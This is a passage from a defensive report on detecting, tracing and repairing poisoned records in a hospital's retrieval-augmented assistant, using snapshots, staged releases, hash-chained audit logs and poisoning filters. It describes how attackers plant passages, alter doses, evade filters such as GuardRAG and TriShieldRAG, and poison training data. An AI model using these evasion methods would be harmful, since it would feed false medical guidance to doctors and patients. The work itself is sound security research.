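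Recomputing the embeddings takes the most time. The laptop's graphics processor embedded the 57,638 documents in 106 seconds with a small model, and 5,000 documents in 462 seconds with a larger one. At those speeds, and counting each record as one document, the hospital's 20,000 nightly changes would take under a minute with the small model and about half an hour with the larger one. Auditing all 10 million records would take about 5 hours with the small model and about 11 days with the larger one. A server would be faster, and the hospital could spread a full audit over several weeks.

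The publisher's vectors can't harm an importer that computes its own embeddings and discards any that arrive with the text. The importer would still need the code check, or signatures like VectorPin's, to detect later tampering with the vectors in its store.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis work for a company that develops commercial software in this area, though they have released their code and data. They tested two embedding models on English text, and only on flat indexes, in which a search compares the question with every stored vector. A store of 10 million records would more likely use an index that divides the vectors into groups and searches only the nearest ones, or one that follows a graph of links between neighbouring vectors. The researchers expect that an importer could check a vector's group the same way as its codes. The links in a graph are harder to check because they don't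 depend on the text alone. Someone who altered them might keep a dosing guideline out of the results even though its text, signature and codes were correct.

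## Comparing snapshots, releasing in stages and restoring a clean copy

A false dose can arrive with a valid signature and a matching vector, but it still makes tonight's store different from last night's. If the hospital group keeps last night's store, it can compare the two before doctors use the new one. It can also restore last night's copy if an error gets past the comparison.

### How versioned tables keep earlier states

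Apache Iceberg and Delta Lake are open-source table formats that organise ordinary files in cloud storage so that they behave like one large database table. Each write adds new files rather than editing existing data files, and creates a new list of the files that make up the table. The old files stay in storage for a while, so software can read the table as it was last Tuesday by using that day's list.

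*Work with table history*, by Databricks, the company that created Delta Lake, gives an example of restoring a table. Version 0 adds a file with two records, and version 1 adds a second file with one more. Version 2 is routine maintenance that combines both files into a third. If someone then restores version 1, the table drops the third file and goes back to the first two. The restore adds version 3 to the history, so someone can undo it too.

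In Iceberg, a snapshot is the state of a table at one point in time. Consecutive snapshots share files, so nightly snapshots take much less space than nightly full copies. The saving shrinks when changes are scattered across many files, because changing one record can mean rewriting its whole file.

### Loading a batch without publishing it

In a staged release, the importer loads a new batch into a separate copy, checks it, and only then makes it live. Apache Iceberg's *Branching and Tagging* describes how to do this with an audit branch, a second line of versions that starts from the current table. The nightly job writes to the branch while readers continue to use the main table. A validation job then checks the branch, and if it passes, the operator moves the main table forward to the branch's latest version, which gives readers all of the night's changes at once.

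In Iceberg's example, a setting in the writing job determines which branch it writes to. A job without that setting would presumably write directly to the main table, so the hospital would need to give only the release job permission to change that table. Moving the main table forward also works only if nothing else has written to it since the branch began, so the method suits one nightly job much better than a dozen connectors that write every few minutes.

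Doctors search an index built from the table, so the hospital would have to build the new index from the branch, test it, and switch the table and the index together.

Holding back a whole batch because of one suspicious record could delay an urgent safety correction among the other 19,999 changes. The release job could keep the previous version of the suspicious record and publish the rest. A longer hold, like the one proposed for Wikipedia's snapshots, helps only if editors at the source are likely to reverse bad edits in the meantime.

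### What to compare

Iceberg's documentation leaves the choice of checks to the operator. These comparisons are fairly cheap, and each has a blind spot.

| Comparison with an earlier version | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Records added, changed and deleted, by source | A source that returns almost nothing, or a wiki with ten times its usual edits | A few altered records among thousands |
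| Accounts that made the changes | An account that has never written to this source | A stolen credential used through the normal connector |
| Near-duplicate passages | Several planted passages that make the same claim | A single altered record |
| Embeddings | A changed embedding model, or a vector that moved although its text did not | A dose changed from 5 mg to 50 mg |
| Answers to fixed test questions | A changed answer on a subject the questions cover | Changes on every other subject |

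Delta Lake's history supplies much of the information for the first two rows. For a nightly merge, it records the number of rows inserted, updated and deleted, along with the user and the time. But it counts rows per operation, so the hospital would get a count for each source only if each source had its own job. The user is whoever ran the job, so if every connector shared one service account, an investigator couldn't use this field to identify which connector made a change.

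Comparing each night's records only with the previous night's misses slow changes, because if someone alters eight records a night, no single night looks unusual. The hospital could also compare its dosing guidelines with the last version that a pharmacist reviewed in full. The pharmacist would see one old text and one new one for each changed guideline, however many times it had changed since that review.

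Comparing embeddings record by record works better than comparing their average. If 250 of a night's 20,000 changed records moved the same distance in the same direction, the average vector would move only 1.25% as far. Even record-by-record comparison is poor at detecting a changed dose, which barely moves the vector.

The hospital could write 500 test questions with agreed answers and put them to the staged copy before each release. Some answers may change only by chance, though. Munir and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo's output still varied at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Comparing which passages the search fetches is more reliable, and the hospital could then check the answers where the passages or their text have changed.

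The questions' value depends on which records they cover. Suppose 500 questions draw on 1,000 records. If someone altered 250 records chosen at random from 10 million, the chance of touching any of those 1,000 would be about 2.5%. But if the hospital has only 1,000 dosing passages, the same number of questions could cover them all. The hospital should also require a second person to approve any change to an expected answer, because a genuine correction and a false edit will both make the test fail.

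### How many records a person would have to read

Reading a random sample requires no guess about which source, account or subject an attacker will use. If reviewers read a share $f$ of the records and $K$ of the records are altered, the chance that they read at least one altered record is approximately

$$P = 1-(1-f)^K$$

In the earlier example, 250 of the 10 million records were altered. Reading 10,000 records at random ($f = 0.001$) gives a 22% chance of including at least one altered record and takes 83 hours at 30 seconds per record. If all 250 arrive in one batch of 20,000 changes, reading 200 of those changes ($f = 0.01$) gives a 92% chance and takes 100 minutes. Sampling new changes is far more efficient than sampling the whole store because it skips the millions of records that haven't changed.

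An attacker can remove most of that advantage by working slowly. If one altered record arrives each night for 250 nights and reviewers read 200 changes a night, each altered record has a 1% chance of selection, and the chance of reading at least one is still 92%. But reaching that chance can take up to 50,000 readings and more than eight months. The chance reaches one half only on the 69th night, when 69 altered records have entered the store.

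All of these figures are based on the assumption that a reader recognises an altered record. In a test reported in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten people with experience of language-processing research judged 600 documents, a quarter of them genuine. They flagged 56.7% of the documents made with PoisonedRAG but only 14.7% of those made with the paper's own attack. The study was too small to show whether readers flag such documents more often than genuine ones.

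If a reader recognises an altered record with probability $r$, then $f$ in the formula becomes $f \times r$.

| What reviewers read | Recognise every altered record | Recognise 56.7% | Recognise 14.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 records from the whole store | 22% | 13% | 4% |
| 200 changes from a batch with all 250 | 92% | 76% | 31% |
| 200 changes a night for 250 nights, with one altered each night | 92% | 76% | 31% |

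A changed dose in an otherwise genuine guideline might be harder to recognise than either kind of document in that study, because the wording seems normal. Showing the old and new text side by side makes a change from 5 mg to 50 mg easy to spot, but the reader must still find out which dose is right.

Sampling is unlikely to catch a single altered record. At 200 readings a night, the record has only a 1% chance of being selected, so a pharmacist would still need to read every change to a dose.

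### Filters for planted passages

Software can examine every record, and researchers have built filters that look for planted passages. Some scan the store before anyone uses it, while others check the passages a search returns for a question.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, start from the observation that attackers often plant several similar passages for the same question. Their filter links each document to its ten nearest neighbours and keeps only the unusually strong links. With $\mu$ as the average similarity across a sample of links and $\sigma$ as the standard deviation, a link survives if its similarity exceeds

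$$\tau = \mu + 2.5\sigma$$

The filter then flags any group of at least three documents that are all linked to one another. Across six collections, it missed an average of 5.7% of ordinary PoisonedRAG passages and wrongly flagged 1.9% of genuine documents. It missed 34.2% when the attacker had full access to the search system and tuned each passage separately, which made the passages less alike. Two existing detectors that examine documents one at a time did worse on the ordinary attack. One missed 98.4% of the passages, and the other missed 35.6% and wrongly flagged 27.9% of genuine documents.

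Nearly all documents are genuine, so even a false-alarm rate of 1.9% can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. One of the six collections had 2.68 million genuine documents and about 500 planted ones. At the measured rates for that collection, the filter would flag about 48,000 genuine documents and 450 planted ones, so fewer than one flagged document in 100 would be planted. In the hospital's store, a rate of 1.9% would mean 190,000 false alarms, or 380 a night if the hospital checked only new changes.

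Jin and colleagues delete everything the filter flags and argue that other documents usually contain the same knowledge. On one collection, the attack changed 97% of answers before the deletions and 6% after. A hospital could not safely do the same, since the deleted documents might include the only guideline for a rare drug.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the passages fetched for each question. Its filter fetches ten passages instead of five, drops near-identical copies, and groups the rest by meaning. It then removes the highest-scoring group of three or more passages. A group's score rises with its relevance to the question, its size and how tightly its passages cluster. In the main tests, with five planted passages per question, the filter removed 87% to 100% of the planted passages that the search fetched and 0% to 10% of the genuine ones.

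The filter also removed 11.4% of passages when there was no attack. When the researchers added genuine passages with the same content in different words, it removed 35.6%, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. This is a serious problem for a medical store, because when the wiki, a guideline and several abstracts all give the same correct dose, their agreement can look like coordination.

TRIS, the filter that Munir and colleagues built, also works on fetched passages, but it discards some genuine ones. In the test with reworded passages, its first two layers removed about 17 of the 50 passages fetched per question. Only about 2.5 of those removed were planted, so the layers discarded roughly a third of the genuine passages.

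| Filter | Effect on attacks that ignore the filter | Genuine passages removed | Effect on attackers who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanBase | Finds 94% of ordinary PoisonedRAG passages | 1.9% | Using fewer or less similar passages can largely evade it, but changes fewer answers |
| GuardRAG | Removes 87–100% of planted passages | 0–10% under attack, 11% without one | Removes 72%, and 23% of answers still change |
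| TRIS | Cuts changed answers from 64–87% to 3–14% | About a third in one test | 32% of answers change on one question set, or 15% with a slower check |

The GuardRAG figure comes from an attacker who could see how the filter responded and chose passages accordingly. Splitting the planted passages into two groups without that feedback barely helped the attacker. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that its filter, RAGuard, remained highly effective after GPT-4 or human writers reworded the planted texts. Rewording is a milder test than letting an attacker learn from the filter's responses.

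A filter can also succeed for a fragile reason. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) found that its first filter blocked every planted passage, but each one scored exactly 0.5, the threshold for blocking. That score came entirely from the passage repeating the user's question. When the attacker stopped repeating the question, all 500 passages got through.

These tests provide little evidence about imports that replace a record. CleanBase and GuardRAG both look for groups of at least three similar passages, and one altered guideline does not form a group. In Munir and colleagues' tests, a single planted passage changed no answers even without a filter, so the results don't show how TRIS would handle an attack that needs only one passage. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on their hardest question set imitated a genuine Wikipedia passage and changed only the answer. A guideline with a changed dose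 would look much like those passages, and comparing it with its earlier version would expose the change more reliably than any of these filters.

### How long the old versions last

An old version is useful only if the hospital still has it when someone notices the problem. Versioned tables delete old files to save space and, by default, do so sooner than most people would expect.

Iceberg keeps snapshots for five days by default and always retains at least one, according to Tabular's *Retain and expire snapshots*, which recommends removing expired snapshots daily. Snowflake's *Apache Iceberg™ tables* gives the same default. Apache Iceberg's documentation notes that nobody can query a snapshot after it expires.

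Delta Lake keeps the history of who wrote what for 30 days but protects old data files for only seven, according to its *Table utility commands*. Vacuum, the clean-up command that deletes those files after the seven days, does not run automatically. Once someone runs it, an attempt to restore the old version fails, according to Microsoft's *delta lake restore*.

Suppose someone alters a guideline on day 0, and clean-up runs every day.

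| Day of discovery | Iceberg defaults | Delta Lake defaults | Daily snapshots kept for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | Clean version available | Clean version available | Clean version available |
| Day 6 | No clean version | Clean version available | Clean version available |
| Day 20 | No clean version | History of the write, but not the old text | Clean version available |
| Day 45 | No clean version | Neither | Every snapshot contains the alteration |

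In the last case, the hospital has 30 snapshots, but none of them helps because the oldest dates from day 15. Taking snapshots every hour instead of every day would not change this, because the hospital needs a clean copy from before day 15.

Tagging selected snapshots in Iceberg takes less storage than keeping them all. A tag is a name attached to one snapshot, with its own expiry date. The documentation suggests keeping one snapshot a week for a month, one a month for six months and one a year forever. However, its example command for the weekly tag keeps the snapshot for only seven days instead of a month, so anyone who copies the command will lose the snapshot early. With monthly tags, the hospital would still have a clean copy on day 45.

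That copy could be up to a month older than the alteration, so restoring the whole store from it could undo as much as 75 days of changes, or 1.5 million writes, nearly all of them legitimate. The old copy is more useful as a reference for repairing particular records.

All of these versions usually sit in the same storage, where an intruder with permission to delete files could destroy them together. Databricks advises against using table history as a long-term backup, and Microsoft's *delta lake time travel* recommends making a full copy instead. Keeping that copy under a separate account would protect it from an intruder using the credentials that write to the store. But long retention adds storage costs, and the old copies also contain records that the hospital may have had a duty to delete.

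### Repairing the store

If the hospital knows which account or batch introduced the false text, it can restore only the affected records. Databricks gives an example command that merges rows from yesterday's version into the current table. The hospital would first need to check whether anyone has legitimately edited the same records since, because restoring the old version would overwrite those edits too.

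The hospital should correct the source before it restores a few records or the whole table, or the next import may bring the false text back. The change cursor also has to match the restored data. If the hospital restores the table from 1 September but leaves the cursor at 15 October, the next incremental update will skip six weeks of changes. Moving the cursor back to 1 September makes the job fetch those changes again.

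Correcting the table does not correct all the data that software has built from it. Many vector stores keep a copy of each passage beside its vector, so a search could still return the false dose. If the store holds only vectors, restoring the text but not the vectors leaves the correct passage with a vector computed from the false one. A cache, which saves recent answers to avoid computing them twice, could repeat the false dose without a search.

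A restore can also create duplicates, because the jobs that keep the index current may treat restored rows as new data, Databricks warns. In its three-record example, the job would process all three again. If maintenance had combined most of the hospital's files since the clean version, a restore could make the job embed nearly all 10 million records again. That would take between 5 hours and 11 days at the laptop speeds given earlier.

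In that example, the job receives the restored rows only as additions. A planted record that the restore removed from the table might therefore remain in the index, because the job receives no instruction to delete it. It is safer to build a new index from the repaired table, empty the caches, run the test questions and then switch over, as in a staged release.

### When an old version is the attack

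Being able to restore old versions also makes rollback attacks easier. After the hospital corrects a wrong dose, an attacker could restore last month's table and bring the wrong dose back. Databricks lets anyone with permission to modify a table restore it, so a stolen connector account might be enough.

Some security systems stop attackers from restoring old data by using a hardware counter that can only go up. They seal each new state of the data with the current count and reject any state with an older one. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) points out that these systems also block administrators who need to undo a mistake. The paper's alternative, Rebound, allows a restore if the person has authority and the version is still eligible, then records who did it and why in a log that exposes tampering. Administrators can mark a compromised version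 as ineligible so that nobody restores it later.

The list of versions needs the same protection as the data. Burke and colleagues describe an attacker who controls the storage and shows an administrator an old list that still has a valid signature. The administrator then restores a version that the administrator's colleagues have since ruled out. Rebound prevents this by sealing the version history together with the current state.

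In tests on a system for releasing software, Rebound added less than a second to simple jobs and less than 5% to complex ones. The tests did not include a table with millions of records, but a hospital would rarely need to restore one, so a slower restore would matter little. The hospital could get part of the benefit without special hardware by requiring two people to approve a restore and denying that permission to every connector.

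### What a trained model keeps

These measures do not repair a model that has already trained on the altered records, because the effect of each record is not confined to a separate part of the model. The developer can go back to a model trained before the alteration or train a new one on a clean snapshot.

Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and could in principle resume from the last one before the model reached an altered record. This saves very little if the altered records are scattered at random. With 250 of them, the first would appear on average after

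$$\frac{1}{251}\approx 0.4\%$$

of the training, so the developer would have to repeat almost all of it. A checkpoint is more useful when the bad data arrived in a late stage, such as fine-tuning on the hospital's own records.

Retraining works only if the developer finds enough of the altered records. If a developer removed 100 of 250 planted documents, 150 would remain. The trigger might then return, because 150 is between the number of documents that failed to plant a trigger in the 250-document study and the number that succeeded. If the altered records teach a false fact about a subject that few other records cover, a much smaller number left in the data might still teach it.

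Machine unlearning is meant to avoid full retraining by adjusting a finished model to behave as if it had never trained on certain examples, for instance by training it to predict them less well. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested several such methods on poisoned image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several types of attack, even with a fairly large computing budget, and the paper concluded that unlearning offered limited benefit over retraining. Later methods may do better, but a developer should test for the poisoned behaviour itself, because a model can lose the ability to recite a document and still act on what it learned from it.

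Ordinary further training doesn't reliably remove planted effects either, since several of those described earlier survived it. A developer who wants to be able to recover should therefore keep each model, and the exact snapshot it was trained on, for longer than an alteration is likely to go unnoticed.

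## What an audit trail must record to trace an alteration

Before the hospital group can restore a false record from a clean copy, it has to find that record and anything else the same person altered. This is much easier with an audit trail, a time-ordered log of who or what changed which data, when, and from which source.

Suppose a doctor reports on 26 September that six days earlier the assistant recommended 50 mg of a blood thinner, when the correct dose was 5 mg. An investigator would need to answer these questions.

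| Question | What the hospital must have recorded |
|---|---|
| Which answer was wrong? | An identifier and time for each answer, with the question and the model's version |
| Which passage caused it? | The identifier and version of every passage in the prompt |
| Which import wrote that passage? | An identifier for each run, stored with every write |
| Which version of the source did it come from? | The source's name, its record and version numbers, and a hash of the original file |
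| Under whose authority? | The account that edited the source, the account that wrote to the store, and anyone who approved the change |
| What else did that import or account write? | An entry for every write, searchable by run and by account |

The hospital has to log answers as well as changes to the store. Without a log of answers, the investigator would have to ask the doctor's question again and hope that the search fetched the same passages, even though the store would have changed about 120,000 times since then.

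### One entry in the change log

The entry for the false dose might look like this, with the hashes shortened.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 5,214,907 |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 02:17:09 |
| Action | Replace |
| Record | Wiki page 412, passage 3 |
| Import run | Nightly run of 14 September |
| Source version | 18, saved on 13 September at 16:52 (replaces 17) |
| Hash of the source page | 7be2… |
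| Software | Versions of the parser and the embedding model |
| Hashes of the old and new text | 41c9… and d07a… |
| Hash of the new vector | 5e16… |
| Editor at the source | Wiki account 2208 |
| Writer to the store | Wiki connector's service account |
| Approval | None required |
| Hash of the previous entry | a8f0… |
| Hash of this entry | 93de… |

The editor and the writer need separate fields because every wiki change reaches the store through the connector's account.

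To find out where the dose changed, the investigator can open version 18 in the wiki's own history. If it gives 50 mg, someone changed the dose on the wiki, and account 2208 is the first to check. If it gives 5 mg, either the parser misread the page or someone altered the text on its way into the store. Running the page through the same version of the parser should show which.

The hospital can use the hash of the old text to confirm that a copy found elsewhere is genuine, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. So the hospital also has to keep the old text, either in the log or in an earlier version of the table.

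### Logging changes as well as jobs

A job log might record that the nightly run finished at 2:40, wrote 20,000 records and had no errors. This helps staff notice a run that failed or never started, but the entry would be the same whether or not one record contained a false dose.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that covers a model's whole life, from training data to use. The log also records human decisions, such as who approved a dataset and on what conditions. Every entry has the same core fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment.

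None of these core fields identifies an individual record, though a free-form field could. The paper's prototype registers whole datasets, each with a version, an origin, a row count, a summary of the processing and an optional hash. If the hospital registered its store this way after every run, it could tell from the log that the store had changed, but not which of the 10 million records had.

An audit trail must also go beyond provenance, the record of where data came from. The provenance of the false passage is version 18 of wiki page 412. The audit trail adds what people and software did to the passage, such as replacing it on 14 September without anyone's approval. This matters most when an intruder writes directly to the store, because the altered passage may keep a label naming its original source.

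The store itself, or the one job allowed to write to it, should create the log entries. If each connector reported its own writes, someone with a stolen connector password could write without reporting anything. The hospital can also check regularly that the text of each record matches the hash in its latest log entry. A mismatch means someone changed the record without logging the change.

The hospital can log which version of an outside library's guideline it received, but usually not who edited it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organisations publish signed pointers to entries in their own logs, along with a few non-sensitive details. The hospital could then check that an entry exists and is unchanged without reading the library's private records.

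### Linking the entries

An intruder who alters a dose may also alter the log. *VCAUSE* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that 72% of security analysts have encountered log tampering.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each new one. The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues uses SHA-256 and starts from the fixed word "GENESIS". Take a log with three entries:

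- $e_1$: account 1035 saves a dose of 5 mg on wiki page 412.
- $e_2$: account 2208 changes the dose to 50 mg.
- $e_3$: account 1640 corrects a phone number on another page.

The software computes

$$h_1=H(\text{GENESIS}\,\|\,e_1),\qquad h_2=H(h_1\,\|\,e_2),\qquad h_3=H(h_2\,\|\,e_3)$$

If an intruder edits $e_2$ to blame account 1035, the entry's hash no longer equals $h_2$. If the intruder also replaces $h_2$, $e_3$ is no longer consistent with the entry before it. A program verifies the log by recomputing every hash from the beginning and reporting the first mismatch.

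The prototype is an open-source Python library that can record training runs, datasets and requests to a model, with a command-line tool for entering approvals and exceptions. It shows that these events can share one log without much new code. The paper reports no measurements of how much the logging slows a system down and no tests of tampering with the log. Its two case studies, a bank's mortgage assistant and software that drafts clinical notes, are invented.

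### When someone controls the whole log

If an intruder can rewrite every entry, they can change $e_2$ and recompute $h_2$ and $h_3$. The new chain is valid, so replaying it does not reveal the change.

Cutting off the end is even easier, because if someone deletes $e_3$, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor knows where the log should end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes software for screening genome designs, explains that a shortened log looks the same as one that was always shorter. To detect the deletion, an auditor needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source outside the log.

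The hospital could send both to an outside party after each nightly run. An intruder could then rewrite only the entries logged since the last message, at most one night's 20,000, without contradicting the outside copy. *QCIVET* (2026) lists several places to keep such a hash, including a transparency log, a timestamping service and a public blockchain.

The outside party must be independent of anyone who might want to change the log. Amazon's cloud logging service, CloudTrail, publishes digests that customers can use to check their logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the check requires trusting Amazon, which is a problem if Amazon is a party to the dispute. Similarly, a hash that the hospital keeps on its own servers would not convince a patient who suspected the hospital of changing the log.

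A secret key can help when no outside party is available. BioFirewall can include a key in each hash, so an intruder who can write to the log but lacks the key can't recompute the chain. Yağız and colleagues describe an older method, published in 1999, that derives a new key for each entry and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine today can't forge yesterday's entries because the machine has already erased yesterday's keys. Anyone checking an entry has to derive all the earlier keys again, which is slow for a long log.

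None of this helps if the intruder controls the logging software when it creates an entry, because the false entry goes into the chain like any other. The wiki's own edit history might expose the false entry if different people administer the wiki and the store.

### From a wrong answer to the passage behind it

Once the hospital has a list of the passages in the doctor's prompt, a pharmacist can read them. Ten passages at 30 seconds each would take five minutes. But the list doesn't prove which passage caused the error. The hospital would need software if it had hundreds of complaints or no list.

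Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduced RAGForensics in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), and they describe it as the first tracing system for retrieval stores. The system starts from a question and the wrong answer a user reported. It fetches the passages most relevant to the question, usually five, and asks a language model whether each one encourages that answer. It sets aside the passages that do, fetches more and repeats until it has five that don't.

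The researchers tested it on three question sets with three attacks, using 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly. It also stayed accurate when attackers who knew the method disguised the planted text by adding the correct answer.

The system can also help rule out an attack. If the model still gives the same wrong answer without the suspect passages, the researchers conclude that the error came from the model itself. Since a model's output can vary by chance, the hospital should repeat the question several times before drawing that conclusion.

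RAGForensics did much worse on attacks that make a system refuse to answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by largely the same team, reports that RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the passages planted by four such attacks. Instructions in those passages misled the language model judging them.

The newer paper's method, RAGOrigin, relies on scores instead of that judgment. It works down the search results in groups and tests whether each group alone produces the wrong answer, stopping when enough groups do not. It then scores each passage $u$ it has examined:

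$$RS(u)=\frac{ES(u)+SC(u)+GC(u)}{3}$$

Here $ES$ is the similarity between the passage's vector and the question's, $SC$ measures how well a language model can predict the question from the passage, and $GC$ measures how likely the wrong answer is given the passage. The method puts all three on a common scale and averages them. It then divides the passages into two groups by score and identifies the higher-scoring group as the source of the wrong answer.

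*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method designed to run after the search but before the model answers, without waiting for a complaint. It measures how strongly each token in the fetched passages affects the model's tendency to begin "Yes, the answer is:". If the same influential words recur across several passages, TRACE checks them a second time and then raises an alert. The recurring words often reveal the answer the attacker wanted.

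| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | Individual passages | Individual passages | A suspicious set of passages |
| Tests | 3 datasets, 3 attacks | 7 datasets, 15 attacks | 3 datasets, 6 models, 1 attack |
| Accuracy | Classified at least 97.4% of passages correctly | In the main tests, wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine passages and missed almost no planted ones | In a balanced setting, detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean searches |
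| Time per question | 5–17 seconds in Chen and colleagues' tests | About 2 seconds on eight GPUs | 1–9 seconds |

RAGOrigin's commercial model fees were at most $0.0004 per complaint, so cost is unlikely to stop a hospital from using it. The times in the table come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

TRACE's false alarms would be a bigger obstacle. If doctors asked 10,000 questions a day, a 13% rate would mean about 1,300 false alarms. The rate rose to 39% on 17 sets of passages chosen because several passages in each set supported the correct answer, which is common in a medical store. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only as a first screen. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which providers of closed models don't normally give to customers.

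Like CleanBase and GuardRAG, TRACE looks for agreement between passages, and it has not been validated on a lone false document such as the hospital's. RAGForensics judges passages one at a time, so it should be able to find a lone guideline that gives 50 mg, though its tests planted at least five passages per question. It might also flag an honest passage that gives 50 mg for another drug, because it looks for the source of an answer and does not check whether the passage is true.

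### From one passage to everything else

After finding the false passage, the investigator can use the logs to look for its effects and for related alterations. The log of answers would list every answer that had this version of the passage in its prompt, so the hospital could warn the doctors who received them. The change log would list everything else from the same run, but that is 20,000 entries, nearly all legitimate, so filtering by wiki account 2208 would be far more useful.

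Copies are harder to follow. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a log in which each entry names the earlier entries it depends on. In its example, a revenue figure refers back to a quarterly calculation, which refers back to a file. If the hospital's software wrote summaries of wiki pages, similar references would lead from page 412 to every summary based on it, but not to a report that a doctor had pasted the answer into by hand.

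If a cloud company stores the log, the investigator must also verify that the company returned every relevant entry, which hash checks on single entries can't establish. Song and colleagues designed VCause for this problem in the system logs of office computers. It gives each item two hashes, one covering everything that led to it and one covering everything that followed from it, so an omission changes the result. Producing a proof for an investigation with 100,000 items took 49 milliseconds, and the system added less than 1% to the computers' workload and 3.36% to the cloud's.

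A simpler option for the hospital's nightly runs is to store the number of entries in each run and one hash over all of them. An investigator who retrieved the whole run could then check that nothing was missing and filter the entries by account.

Even a complete log has limits as evidence. Ojewale and colleagues note that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not that one caused another. Account 2208 may belong to a trainee who misread a guideline, or to someone whose password an attacker stole. The hospital's log could not distinguish these two cases, but the wiki's sign-in records might. The Hugging Face investigators also depended on records from outside the company.

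### Why training data is harder to trace

When a model answers from a document store, its prompt contains the few retrieved documents that could have altered the answer. If the alteration came through training, any document in the corpus could be a source, because each may have changed the model's weights slightly.

The most direct way to test whether a document caused an altered answer is to remove it and ask the question again. This takes seconds with a store, but with a training corpus it would mean retraining the model for each document. Even then, the test could miss every planted document. In the 250-document study, retraining with 249 of the planted documents would probably give the same result, so none of the 250 would look responsible.

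Other methods analyse a model's weights or its gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the output. RAGForensics points out that operators who use someone else's model usually can't see either. The model's developer can see both, but still has to search a corpus that may contain billions of documents.

An audit trail is more useful when the hospital already knows that an import was bad, because it can use a log of which snapshot trained which model to identify the models to test. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording the sources of each corpus, the filters applied to it, the resulting version and the settings of each training run. Recording the order of the training documents would also help, because it shows which checkpoints came before the bad data.

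### What the EU requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. Ojewale and colleagues say the purpose is to let regulators verify that a system operated as intended. Article 12 lists in detail what to log only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

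Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention data imports. An import that changes a high-risk system's answers could create a risk, so there is a reasonable case for logging it. But the article doesn't clearly require an entry for each changed record, and a company might argue that a log of import jobs is enough. The article doesn't apply to retrieval systems that aren't high-risk.

The duties for high-risk systems have also been postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The hospital would still have little reason to wait, since it can't reconstruct entries it never recorded.

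### Storage and personal data

An import log takes up little storage. At 1 KB per entry, 20,000 changes a night take up 20 MB, or 7.3 GB a year. Adding 5 KB of text for each changed record would bring the total to about 44 GB a year. That is less than the 50 GB of system logs that 100 computers produce in a day in an example from Song and colleagues.

Personal data is harder to handle. Doctors may type patients' details into their questions, and the change log records the names of the staff who edited each page. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted in some circumstances, but deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain.

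One solution is to separate the content from the entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that stores sensitive content in encrypted form and clears it when the retention period ends. The entry and its hash remain, so the chain can still be verified. An investigator could then see that someone changed a record on 14 September, but not what the record had contained.

Even the hash can reveal personal data if the original text was short. Someone who had the plain hash of a date of birth could compute the hashes of all 36,525 dates in a century and find the match almost instantly. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the hospital deletes the random value along with the text.

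The hospital could also keep some details longer than others. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing descriptions of events instead of raw text where possible, and logging who reads the log, so that it isn't used to watch staff. The hospital might delete the full text of questions after 30 days but keep the list of passages behind each answer for several years. It could then still count the answers that had relied on a false dose. It would also have to keep the names of the doctors who received those answers in order to warn them.
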